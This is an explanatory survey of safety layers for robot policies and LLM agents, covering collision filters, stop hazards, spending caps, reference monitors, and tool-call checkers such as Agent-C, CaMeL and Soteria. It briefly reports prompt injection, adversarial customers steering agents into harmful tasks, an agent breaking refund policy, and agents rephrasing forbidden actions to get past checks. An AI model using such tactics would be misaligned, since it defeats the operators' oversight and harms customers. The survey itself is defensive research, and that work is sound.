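Force limits and scanners protect people, but they don't stop a robot from knocking over a glass on its way to a plate. Several research groups have put collision filters beneath learned policies to prevent such accidents. Their experiments are the best available measurements of how safety layers perform with planners that nobody can verify. They also show how much harder it is to prevent collisions when the layer has to recognise objects.

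Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, used a layer called ATACOM. The designer writes each rule as an inequality, for example that the gap between the forearm and a box must not fall below zero. The layer then turns the policy's command a into a safe command:

a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B·a

The matrix B reshapes the command so that the robot can move freely along the boundary of the permitted region but not across it. The first term compensates for motion that would happen without any command. The second pushes the robot back if a disturbance has carried it over the boundary. The matrix and both terms depend on the robot's current state, so the layer recalculates them 60 times a second, while the policy issues 15 commands a second.

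In the main test, a vision-language-action model called π0 controlled a real arm that had to pick up objects and put them in a box. Without the safety layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. Tölle and colleagues report that with the layer, every trajectory was safe and the average task took 25 seconds instead of 23. The layer made the arm succeed less often on the hardest task, which had up to three obstacles, but more often on the easiest, where hitting the table had been spoiling its grasp. The researchers drew the bounding boxes around the obstacles themselves, so these results do not cover mistakes in perception. They say the method's main limitation is that every constraint must be known in advance.

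In another test, a policy called Octo played air hockey. It broke the limits on the arm's movement even though all its training demonstrations were safe, and adding ATACOM prevented the violations. This is useful evidence against relying on safe training data, but it is less clear how much of the evidence comes from hardware. The longer paper describes the comparison as 500 simulated episodes, followed by a trial of the filtered policy on a real robot. A shorter paper from the same group, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), describes what appears to be the same comparison as a test on the physical robot.

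AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *VLSA*, finds the obstacle automatically. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space.
3. The program encloses the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and calculates the gap h between them.
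4. Before each movement, a solver picks the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −10h.

The last condition is a control barrier function, like the one that would slow the cart gently. It allows the gap to shrink at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 5 cm wide, but at only 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm wide. The solver takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 1/47 of the time the policy takes.

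Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes in which everyday objects obstruct the robot. AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked objects into its own path. Collisions still occurred in almost a third of the episodes, even though the method has a proof of safety. The proof covers only the gripper, and it assumes that the program has found the right object and enclosed all of it. In the experiments, the vision-language model sometimes identified the wrong obstacle, the cameras sometimes gave the wrong position or size for an obstacle, and the unprotected forearm could hit things.

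The *VLPSA* filter also protects the rest of the arm. Its developers ran both systems again under one protocol:

| System | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

*VLPSA* reduced collisions to a third of the AEGIS figure but completed fewer tasks. The two systems are about equal in the last column, so the choice depends on how much worse a collision is than an unfinished task. For human safety, the first column matters most. The AEGIS result is also somewhat inflated, because the developers supplied the correct name of the obstacle instead of asking a vision-language model.

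Even with noiseless simulated sensors, about one VLPSA episode in eleven ended in a collision. According to the paper, the causes were obstacles that no camera had seen, objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator. In a separate trial, a real arm placed a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The filter ran 150 times a second and its map of the surroundings was updated 40 times a second. An obstacle can still approach too fast for the arm to avoid it without exceeding its speed limit.

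Moving obstacles are also difficult because earlier filters query a vision-language model only at the start of a task, according to *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The model is too slow to run continuously, so if an object moves, the filter protects the wrong place. The paper's own filter uses the policy's internal attention signals to identify which object the robot is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. This is fast, but it makes the safety layer depend on the planner. If the robot is reaching for the wrong object, the filter may stop protecting that object.

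Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, avoids this by tracking the obstacle's image from frame to frame. In simulations with six patterns of obstacle motion, including one with a stationary obstacle, collisions fell from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%. On a small physical arm, they fell from 11 out of 16 episodes to 3 out of 16, which is encouraging but a very small sample. Agarwal acknowledges that the mathematical guarantee does not hold for the system as built, because the obstacle can move between measurements. The system also has no certified fallback. If the solver finds no safe command, the robot carries out the policy's original one, so the planner has full control when the filter fails. Parma and colleagues' controller brakes in the same situation.

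Other work builds the constraints into the policy's process for generating movements. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success on SafeLIBERO. Its success rate is the highest of these results, but the test protocols differ too much for a ranking. This approach weakens the separation between the planner and its protection. Researchers are also trying to state the rules in ordinary language. The filters in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reduced collisions, but collision rates remained high on two tasks when the filters worked from camera images.

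Most of the remaining errors come from deciding what to avoid. The scanner in the packing cell never has to do this, but a collision filter has to keep the gripper away from the glass while letting it touch the banana. That takes some understanding of the task, as does recognizing many of the hazards for software agents.

Filters can also disrupt the policy's behavior. AEGIS sometimes steered the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, and the policy then behaved erratically or failed to return to the task. With VLPSA, the arm sometimes kept trying to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes more varied training demonstrations so that the policy can carry on after a correction. The robot should be safe without this training, but its usefulness depends on it.

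Google DeepMind proposes a similar division of labour, in which Gemini Robotics connects to each robot's own safety controllers. Its 2025 announcement lists avoiding collisions, limiting contact forces and keeping mobile robots stable as examples of established safety measures. In practice, the robot's manufacturer has to supply those controllers, because the limits depend on the machine's mass, brakes and tools.

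### When stopping is dangerous

A stop can also hurt people. If an arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. This is one reason the clamping limits are lower than the impact limits, and a worker needs a way to release the arm without motor power. Gravity can also pull down an arm that loses power. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 newly requires an arm to stay in a safe position if the power fails.

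Gravity is a much bigger problem for a humanoid, which falls when its motors lose torque. A 60 kg robot that topples, lowering its centre of mass by 0.8 m, releases about 470 joules. In the spring model above, a permissible blow to the chest delivers 1.6 joules. Only part of the falling robot's energy would reach a person underneath, but even 1% would be about three times the permissible amount.

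When the G1 humanoid halts and stays balanced on its feet, the halt resembles a category 2 stop because the motors keep their power. A humanoid could also sit or lie down in a controlled way before the power goes off. People also have to stay outside the area where the robot could fall, since one that is 1.7 m tall can hit someone 1.7 m away by toppling over.

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover humanoids in homes. As of June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun consulting its members. The wider enquiry, approval and publication were still to come. A second part will cover installing these robots.

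Self-driving cars have a similar difficulty, because other cars may hit one that stops in a traffic lane. Many are programmed to pull over after a fault or a collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath it. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7.7 mph, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for the companies' boards.

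Cruise said in its November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the collision-detection software had classified the impact as a side collision. The car then pulled over to get out of traffic, as it was designed to do. This was the wrong fallback because staying where it was would have been safer for the woman, but the software had no correct information that she was there.

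In the terms of the Simplex proof, the car was outside the region from which pulling over was safe, and its safety layer could not measure that. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. A stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind, so this rule also depends on the software identifying the type of collision.

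## Permissions, caps and tool-call checks on software agents

The operator of a software agent, like the installer of a robot, can set limits in advance on the tools the agent may use, the data it can reach, and the amount it may spend, send or delete. A spending cap is about as firm a limit as a robot's speed cap, but a permission to send email is a much weaker one, because the harm depends on what the email contains.

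### Permissions, allowlists, isolation and caps

Least privilege means giving each program only the access that its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it in their design principles for secure computers in the 1970s, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies those principles to agents in companies. The refund agent needs to read orders, issue refunds and write to customers. It does not need to change prices or read staff salaries, so its account should not allow either. Tallam adds that an agent that delegates work should pass on less authority than it has. If the refund agent asks a second agent to translate a complaint, the translator needs the text but not access to the payment service.

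An allowlist names what an agent may do and blocks everything else. A blocklist blocks only what it names, so it misses any danger its writers did not think of. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives an example of an allowlist for a simulated household robot. The rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so it protects a laptop without mentioning laptops. This one rule prevented 96 hazardous scenarios in the paper's tests.

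Network isolation is the closest equivalent to the fence around a robot cell. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe AI reviewers that run in containers with no network connection. Trusted software first collects the data each reviewer needs and supplies it as a read-only file. If a malicious instruction takes control of a reviewer, it can affect the outside only through the reviewer's vote and written reasons. The refund agent needs some network connections, but the shop can block all except those to the order database, the payment service and the mail server.

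Caps limit quantities, such as the number of calls per minute, the money spent per day or the number of records deleted. Suppose the shop allows D euros of refunds a day. If s is the total paid so far and c is the amount of a new request, the layer allows the payment only when:

s + c ≤ D

The refund total starts at zero and no permitted payment can take it above D, so it never exceeds D. The Simplex proof uses the same induction, but this case is easier because the total stays where it is when the layer blocks a call, while the cart keeps rolling until its brakes take effect. The fallback is to pay nothing more, so there is no braking distance to calculate.

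The protection a cap gives depends on the quantity it limits. With a limit of €100 per refund and 20 refunds an hour, a faulty agent could still pay out €48,000 in a day. A cap of €1,000 on the daily total prevents this, even if the agent splits a large claim into smaller ones. The cap also has to cover every copy of the agent, because ten copies with separate caps could pay out €10,000 between them. If two copies share a cap but both read a total of €950 before either pays, each can approve another €50 and the total reaches €1,050. To prevent this, the layer has to reserve the money for one request before it answers the next.

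Some purchases keep costing money after the tool call. If an agent is allowed to rent a server or start a subscription, the safety layer should count the full commitment against the spending cap at the start or be able to cancel it later.

### The reference monitor

All of these limits depend on a checkpoint that the agent cannot bypass. The classic description comes from the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which James P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it had to assume that some of them would run hostile programs. The report describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or equipment, and gives three requirements for building one:

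- Programs must be unable to tamper with it.
- Every access must go through it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The safety controller in the packing cell comes close to meeting all three, and the Simplex proof depends on the first two.

In the shop, keeping the payment password inside the layer works only if there is no other route to the payment service. An agent that can also run commands on the server might find the password in a file and bypass the layer's rule. A daily cap easily meets the size requirement because it takes only a few lines of code. A layer with dozens of rules, database queries and a general-purpose logic program is harder to examine, and a language model acting as the judge fails the size requirement altogether.

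### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and can halt the program before a forbidden one. The paper proves that even a perfect monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". The term is narrower here than in ordinary speech, since a rule is a safety property only if every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing the program does afterward can repair it. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property because the violation occurs the moment the excess payment goes out.

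A monitor cannot enforce "every approved claim is eventually paid" by halting the agent. However long the customer has waited, the agent could still pay later, so the rule is never definitively broken. Computer scientists call such requirements liveness properties. Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable, but halting the agent when the deadline passes still leaves the customer unpaid.

A monitor cannot enforce limits on information flow exactly, because it sees only one course of events. Suppose a customer asks whether her neighbour has ordered a lamp, and the agent replies "yes". The reply reveals something only if the agent would have replied differently had the neighbour not ordered one, and the monitor cannot observe that. It can instead enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the intended one. In Tallam's example, an agent may not send anything outside the company once it has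 read confidential material in the same session. This prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that a cancelled order must come with a refund. The monitor can hold back the cancellation until the agent requests the refund, then send both. If the agent never requests the refund, the order stands and the customer has lost nothing. This works when the agent can continue without the real result of the first action, but an agent often needs the reply to one call before it can choose the next. The payment may also fail after the cancellation has gone through.

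Modifying a tool call is the software equivalent of filtering a robot's movements to adjust them. The refund layer could change a €400 refund to €40 and let the call proceed. Tallam lists six responses beyond allowing and denying: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the call, deferring it and rolling back an effect. Modifying a call suits numbers with an obvious correct value. It is riskier for an email address, because the nearest permitted recipient may be the wrong person.

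### One refund request, step by step

The customer with the broken lamp paid €40, and the agent asks the payment service for €400. A layer that checks the request could work as follows:

1. Request. The language model writes a tool call containing the tool's name, the order number, the amount and the payment method.
2. Parse. The layer converts this text into separate values and rejects the call if one is missing or of the wrong type. It should send on the values it has parsed instead of the original text. Otherwise the payment service might read "1.000" as a thousand after the layer has read it as one.
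3. Rule lookup. The layer finds the rules for refunds. If a tool has no rules, the safe default is to block it.
4. State lookup. The layer reads the order record, which shows a price of €40, no earlier refund and payment by credit card. It also reads the day's total.
5. Decision. The request exceeds €40, so the layer blocks it. It could also reduce the amount or ask an employee.
6. Reply and log. The agent receives an error message with the reason and can try again with €40. The layer records the request, the values it read, the rule and the decision.

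Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested a similar case with their system, Agent-C. A simulated customer wanted to return an order she had paid for by credit card, with the refund sent to her PayPal account. She was scripted to complain if the agent refused. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

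Agent-C keeps a record τ of every call, its result and the relevant data at the time. When the model proposes a call, the program adds it to the record and asks a logic solver whether τ can still be part of some sequence that satisfies the rules Ψ:

allow the call only if τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable

This matches Schneider's definition, since Agent-C blocks a call only when no later action could correct the violation. If the solver finds no permitted continuation, Agent-C discards the call. That is a better default than that of Agarwal's robot filter, which executes the original command when it finds no safe alternative.

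Agent-C's rule language also lets developers require later actions, for example that an agent that opens a file must close it. If the model stops with the file still open, Agent-C can mark the run as an error but cannot make the model close the file, which is the limit Schneider described. Agent-C's theorem covers every run that ends normally and every individual call that Agent-C allows.

The theorem also assumes that nothing else changes the data during the check. In a real shop, an employee might refund the lamp by hand after the layer has read the order and before the agent's payment goes out. The layer would then be relying on outdated data, like a robot with an old distance reading. The payment service can prevent this by making the check and the payment one indivisible operation.

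### How well the built systems work

AgentSpec has the simplest rules, each with a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a preset action or ask the language model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider returns the decision to the planner, so that response is not a safety layer in the sense used for robots.

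Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent told to write risky code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Inspection showed that in two of the 25 risk categories the agent had not written the flaw in question. Without those categories, the rules caught 91%. Acting as the user, the researchers then let about one in six of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. In tests with the simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, so a layer of this kind usually has enough time to act.

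AgentSpec does less well on rules that depend on the order of events or on facts in a database. In Kamath and colleagues' simulated shop, it raised the share of conversations without a violation from 38% to 84% for the open model Qwen3-32B, while Agent-C reached 100%. The researchers developed Agent-C and wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the comparison may understate what AgentSpec can do. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that many business rules need a layer with memory and access to records.

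Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 scenarios in which a customer of the shop tries to make the agent break the rules. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful task in five of them without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C raised the share of ordinary shop tasks completed without a violation from 76.5% to 80.5% for Sonnet 4.5, and from 11.3% to 42.1% for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model tested. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for every model, which is the strongest evidence here that a safety layer for software need not depend on the quality of its planner. The agent's usefulness still depends on the planner, since Qwen3-8B failed more than half of the tasks. Agent-C made the average task 44% slower with Qwen3-32B.

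Part of the gain in completed tasks comes from how Agent-C handles a blocked call. When the operator runs an open model, Agent-C can have the model regenerate only the faulty part of the call. With commercial models, it has to repeat the whole request. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of shop tasks with the first method and 36.5% with the second. Neither method allowed a violation, because the check alone determines which calls go out.

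CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One writes a plan from the user's request and never sees untrusted material, while the other reads that material but has no tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every tool call. For the refund agent, the program would record that a bank account number came from a customer's email, and a rule could forbid payments to that account.

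CaMeL is a practical example of replacing an information-flow limit with a stricter rule. It tracks the origin of data and blocks forbidden combinations, so it does not have to work out what an email reveals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. The design suits tasks in which the user's request determines the steps. It fits the refund agent less well, because the customer's untrusted message is also the request.

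Progent, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to ordinary permissions. It attaches rules to each tool that limit its arguments to allowed values, such as a list of approved recipients. Developers can write the rules, or a language model can draft them from the user's request and revise them as the task proceeds. Using a model fits the permissions closely to each task, but the operator must then also trust the model.

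*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the whole plan before the agent acts. The language model writes its plan as a diagram of steps and branches, and a theorem-proving program checks that every path through it obeys the rules. In one example, a plan to cancel a flight checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours but not whether any of the flights has already departed. The program rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools. The agent may deviate from an approved plan during execution, so a monitor also checks each call.

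Checking the plan helps enforce rules about what an agent must do later. One rule in the tests required an agent to read a file back after writing to it. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot ensure this, but a plan check can require the step on every path. If the agent then skips it, the system detects the omission when the task ends.

The tests covered 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four language models. Two simulate customer service, one at an airline and one at a shop. The third, Toolathlon, is broader, and the 43 tasks the researchers selected from its 108 involved files, documents and the command line. No run with Soteria broke a rule. Without the monitor, verified plans still led to 12 violations on the 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash.

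Soteria's effect on completed tasks depends on whether tasks completed with a violation count. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 46.5% to 90.4% on shop tasks and from 11.6% to 18.6% on Toolathlon. But the unprotected agent finished 30.2% of Toolathlon tasks if those with violations are included, so Soteria reduced that total by more than a third. Some of the violations may have been minor, such as failing to read a file back. He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict, which fits their customer-service results better than their Toolathlon results.

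Planning also costs money. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it, because Soteria wrote a new plan after each message from the customer. A Toolathlon task needed only one plan, and Soteria cut its cost by more than half.

| System | What the operator has to trust | Who writes the rules | Safety result | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The rules, the code that tests their conditions and the hook into the agent | Developers, users or a language model | No hazardous household tasks carried out | Safe household tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
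| Agent-C | The rules, the solver and the data it reads | Developers, or a language model in one test | No violations | Sonnet 4.5 in the shop rose from 76.5% to 80.5% |
| CaMeL | The program that runs the plan, the data labels and the rules | Developers | Nearly all AgentDojo attacks stopped | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent | The rule checker and any model that drafts rules | Developers, users or a language model | Its developers report far fewer successful attacks | Roughly unchanged, by their account |
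| Soteria | The rules, the descriptions of the tools and the monitor | A language model drafts and people check | No violations | Opus 4.6 in the shop rose from 46.5% to 90.4% |

The percentages for Agent-C and Soteria count only tasks completed without a violation. The tests differ too much to rank the systems, and newer models may break fewer rules without help.

### Full conformance to which rules?

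Soteria's score of 100% follows partly from how it was measured. The monitor blocks any call that breaks one of its formal rules, and the researchers count violations of the same rules. A perfect score therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules express what the airline or the shop wanted.

A language model drafted Soteria's rules from each policy document, and the researchers then checked the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing the results, the researchers still found and corrected wrong or missing rules. An operator would have to find such errors in live use, perhaps after a customer had found them. The clause-by-clause check covered only rules about data changes that are visible in a record of tool calls. A promise of €500 in an email to a customer could break the shop's policy without breaking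 any of the formulas.

Rules that people write can also contain errors. The policy in the PayPal case allows refunds to an existing gift card in the customer's own account, but the formal rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. The refund tool may check this, but full conformance to the rule does not by itself rule out a payment to someone else's card. The harm score in the adversarial tests is more informative because the researchers listed the harmful actions for each scenario by hand, without relying on the formal rules.

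In a further test, Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for the shop. Qwen3-8B scored the same with these rules as with the handwritten ones, although the generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. This is encouraging, but the test used one small model and cooperative customers.

Wang and colleagues got less favourable results with rules written by OpenAI's o1. For the household robot, the rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they missed almost three in ten unsafe cases. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For the code agent, some rules protected only the sensitive files that had appeared in the examples. Unlike a model's judgement during a task, a model-written rule is easy to read and correct before use, but someone has to review it. Human authors can also miss hazards when they write rules.

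### Quantities, channels and effects that spread

A daily refund cap limits the loss whether the agent misreads a price, follows a hidden instruction or deliberately cheats. In this respect it is like a robot's force limit. Caps on deletions also work regardless of the agent's intentions, but they count records without measuring their value. He and Yu describe an agent that has to free disk space and finds a folder called "active" among the backups. It assumes the name means backups still in progress and deletes the contents, which are the only usable restore points. The agent has permission and the command is valid, and even a strict limit on the number of files might not prevent the deletion. Force limits have a similar gap, since a robot holding a knife can injure someone without exceeding its limit.

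Permission to send email controls whether an agent can use email, but not what it sends or to whom. Sandboxes, which restrict a program's access to the rest of a computer, have the same limitation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A cap of ten emails an hour would reduce spam, but one email can contain the whole customer list. An allowlist of recipients is stronger because it limits who can receive the data, but the refund agent has to write to any customer who complains, including a dishonest one.

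Harm can also come from a series of permitted steps. The refund agent's job includes reading a customer's file and answering email, but together these steps can leak the customer's data. Tallam argues that ordinary access control misses this because it judges each request separately. The systems that record earlier calls can catch such a series if someone has written a rule for it.

Digital effects can continue after an agent stops. A robot arm that has stopped with its brakes holding can transfer no more energy to a person, but people the agent has never dealt with can still copy a leaked file thousands of times. He and Yu describe an agent that tries to fix a database connection by opening the database to the entire internet. The agent may finish its task after this one small change, but the database stays open, and outsiders do the damage later. A cancelled order can prompt a warehouse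 system to resell the goods and an accounting system to change its books. A limit on the agent's own actions covers the first effect in such a chain but may not cover the rest. It also cannot undo what got through before anyone stopped the agent.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single checkpoint can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In their example of a care robot, the first layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and policies and derives limits on speed and force. The second checks the state of the building, and the third enforces the limits while the robot moves. They place AgentSpec and Agent-C in the first layer, which understates Agent-C a little, since it reads the order record at the moment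 of the call. But Agent-C can read only the facts for which a developer has written a query, and the shop has no equivalent of a joint force sensor for measuring the harm done by an email.

He and Yu try to fill this gap with the judgement of several AI reviewers, which have different roles and underlying models. The reviewers examine each proposed change to a company's computer systems and the evidence for it. In tests on invented incidents, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. The safety figures leave out ambiguous cases, where judgement would matter most. Unlike a fixed permission, the panel can consider why the agent wants to open a database, but nobody can analyse and test the panel as completely as Anderson's third requirement demands.

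## Hazard lists and harms that depend on context

A safety layer can only have rules against dangers that someone has foreseen. Factory engineers list the hazards before they choose a scanner or set a speed limit. The list can be nearly complete because the machine, its job and its surroundings are fixed. A software agent that attempts whatever its user asks has no fixed job, and the same action may be harmless for one user and harmful for another.

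### How a hazard list closes

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, describes the usual method. The designer first states the limits of the machine: what it is for, how people might foreseeably misuse it, how much space it needs and who will go near it. The designer then looks for hazards such as crushing, shearing, entanglement, impact, burns and electric shock at every stage of the machine's life, including cleaning and repair. The risk from each hazard depends on how severe the injury could be and how likely it is. If the risk is too high, the best remedy is to design the hazard away. The next best is a guard or a protective device, and warnings cover only the risk that remains.

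A protective device that has to react to something needs a safety function. Part of the list for the packing cell might look like this:

| Hazard | How it could happen | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The arm strikes a worker collecting a box | The scanner detects the worker and the safety controller removes the torque |
| Crushing | The arm pins a worker against a post | The same stop, and enough space between the arm and the post |
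| Shearing | The gripper closes on a finger | A limit on gripping force |
| Flying parts | The gripper loses a part at speed | A fence, and a stop when the grip fails |
| Falling arm | The power fails | Brakes that engage without power |
| Unexpected restart | The arm starts while someone is cleaning a sensor | A reset button outside the cell |

A hazard list is closed when further analysis is unlikely to add a new kind of hazard. The packing cell's list is nearly closed because the arm can injure someone only through a few forms of energy, mainly motion, gravity, electricity and heat. An engineer can trace each one from its source to a person's body. Changing the planner to a new learned policy adds no new source of energy, so most of the hazard table stays valid.

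Putting a robot to a new use can change which hazards belong on the list. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on contact force. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

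### The same exercise for software agents

HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, helps analysts find hazards systematically. They take something a system is meant to do and use guidewords to ask how it could go wrong. McDermid and colleagues list four of these: omission, commission, too much and other than. For the refund agent, omission would be a valid claim that the shop never pays, and commission a refund that nobody asked for. "Too much" covers the €400 refund for a €40 lamp, and "other than" covers a payment to the wrong account. Applying the same questions to the agent's emails gives a longer list:

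| Hazard | How it could happen | Possible safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Refund too large | The model enters €400 for €40 | Block refunds above the price in the order record |
| Refund paid twice | The agent repeats a call after a network error | Check for earlier refunds |
| Wrong recipient | A hidden instruction supplies another account | Pay only to the original payment method |
| Valid claim unpaid | The model misreads the complaint | Send open claims to an employee after a deadline |
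| Disclosure of data | The agent answers a question about a neighbour's order | Give the agent only the records of the customer who wrote |
| False claim | The lamp is not broken | None that works from the shop's records alone |
| Dangerous advice | The agent tells a customer to tape up a cracked cable and keep using the lamp | None that works without judging the text |

The layer can handle the first five hazards by comparing a request with records, permissions or a clock. It cannot detect a false claim, but the price of the lamp limits the loss. Dangerous advice is harder because the loss has no such limit and the danger depends on what a sentence means. The shop could remove this hazard by letting the agent choose only from approved replies. That would follow the ISO 12100 preference for designing hazards away, but the agent could no longer answer unusual questions.

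A general assistant might have access to a user's email and to a code shell, which runs any command the assistant writes. Here the analysis goes wrong earlier:

| Hazard | Example | What determines whether it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of data | The assistant deletes a folder to free space | Whether anyone needs the files and has another copy |
| Disclosure | It emails a spreadsheet | What the recipient is allowed to know |
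| Attack | It searches a server for weaknesses | Whether the server's owner agreed |
| Fraud | It writes a request for payment | Whether the debt exists |
| Injury | It changes a setting on a connected device | What the device controls |

The last column replaces the safety functions because the command alone does not determine whether any of these actions is harmful. A layer could block all five, but then the assistant could not tidy a disk, send a report or test its owner's security. Guidewords do not help much either, because "too much" has a clear meaning for a refund but none for a shell command until someone states the command's purpose. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that the idea of a deviation works for conventional systems because their scope is tight.

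The number of possible call sequences adds to the problem. An agent with three tools can make five calls in 3⁵ = 243 sequences, which a team could group and examine. With 20 tools, there are 3.2 million sequences, even ignoring what each call contains. A single shell call can contain an entire program, so the number of calls doesn't limit what the analyst has to consider.

Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, describe mosaic attacks, in which several innocuous tasks together make up a cyberattack. They also warn that an agent may rephrase a forbidden action until it gets past the policy. The list of tools can also mislead an analyst. In their deliberately odd example, a tool labelled "deliver pizza" fires a cannon. The paper proposes research directions and reports no experiments.

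### A soft toy on a hot stove

Robots that accept ordinary-language instructions already have the same difficulty as the general assistant. Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear the floor, and it puts a soft toy on a hot stove, where the toy may catch fire. The arm moves slowly, the toy is light and nobody is nearby, so the robot stays within every force and speed limit. A filter that prevents collisions may not help either, because the robot has to bring the toy close to the stove to put it there.

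Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, use the toy to illustrate the second of three kinds of safety:

- Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as those on force, joint angles and distance from obstacles.
- Decision safety means choosing actions that make sense in context. Putting the toy on the stove violates it.
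- Human-centred safety means behaving in ways that people intend, understand and can predict. A robot that keeps a safe distance may still frighten someone by suddenly moving behind them.

They argue in a position paper, accepted for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, that no existing type of protection covers all three. Safety training improves a model's usual behaviour, but it adds nothing outside the model to stop it when it makes a mistake. Physical filters can enforce a distance, but they cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A language model that reviews plans might identify that danger, but it can be wrong or be manipulated by a malicious prompt, and it is too slow to prevent a collision. Systems that learn people's preferences have no hard limits to enforce, and different people may want different things.

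Kim and colleagues propose a monitor that assesses risks and two gates that act on its findings. A decision gate accepts or rejects plans, and an action gate corrects movements. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, leaving the robot frozen and still holding the pan. The proposed system would instead increase the distance that the action gate enforces, for example from 0.3 m to 1.0 m. The robot could then slow down and set the pan down farther away.

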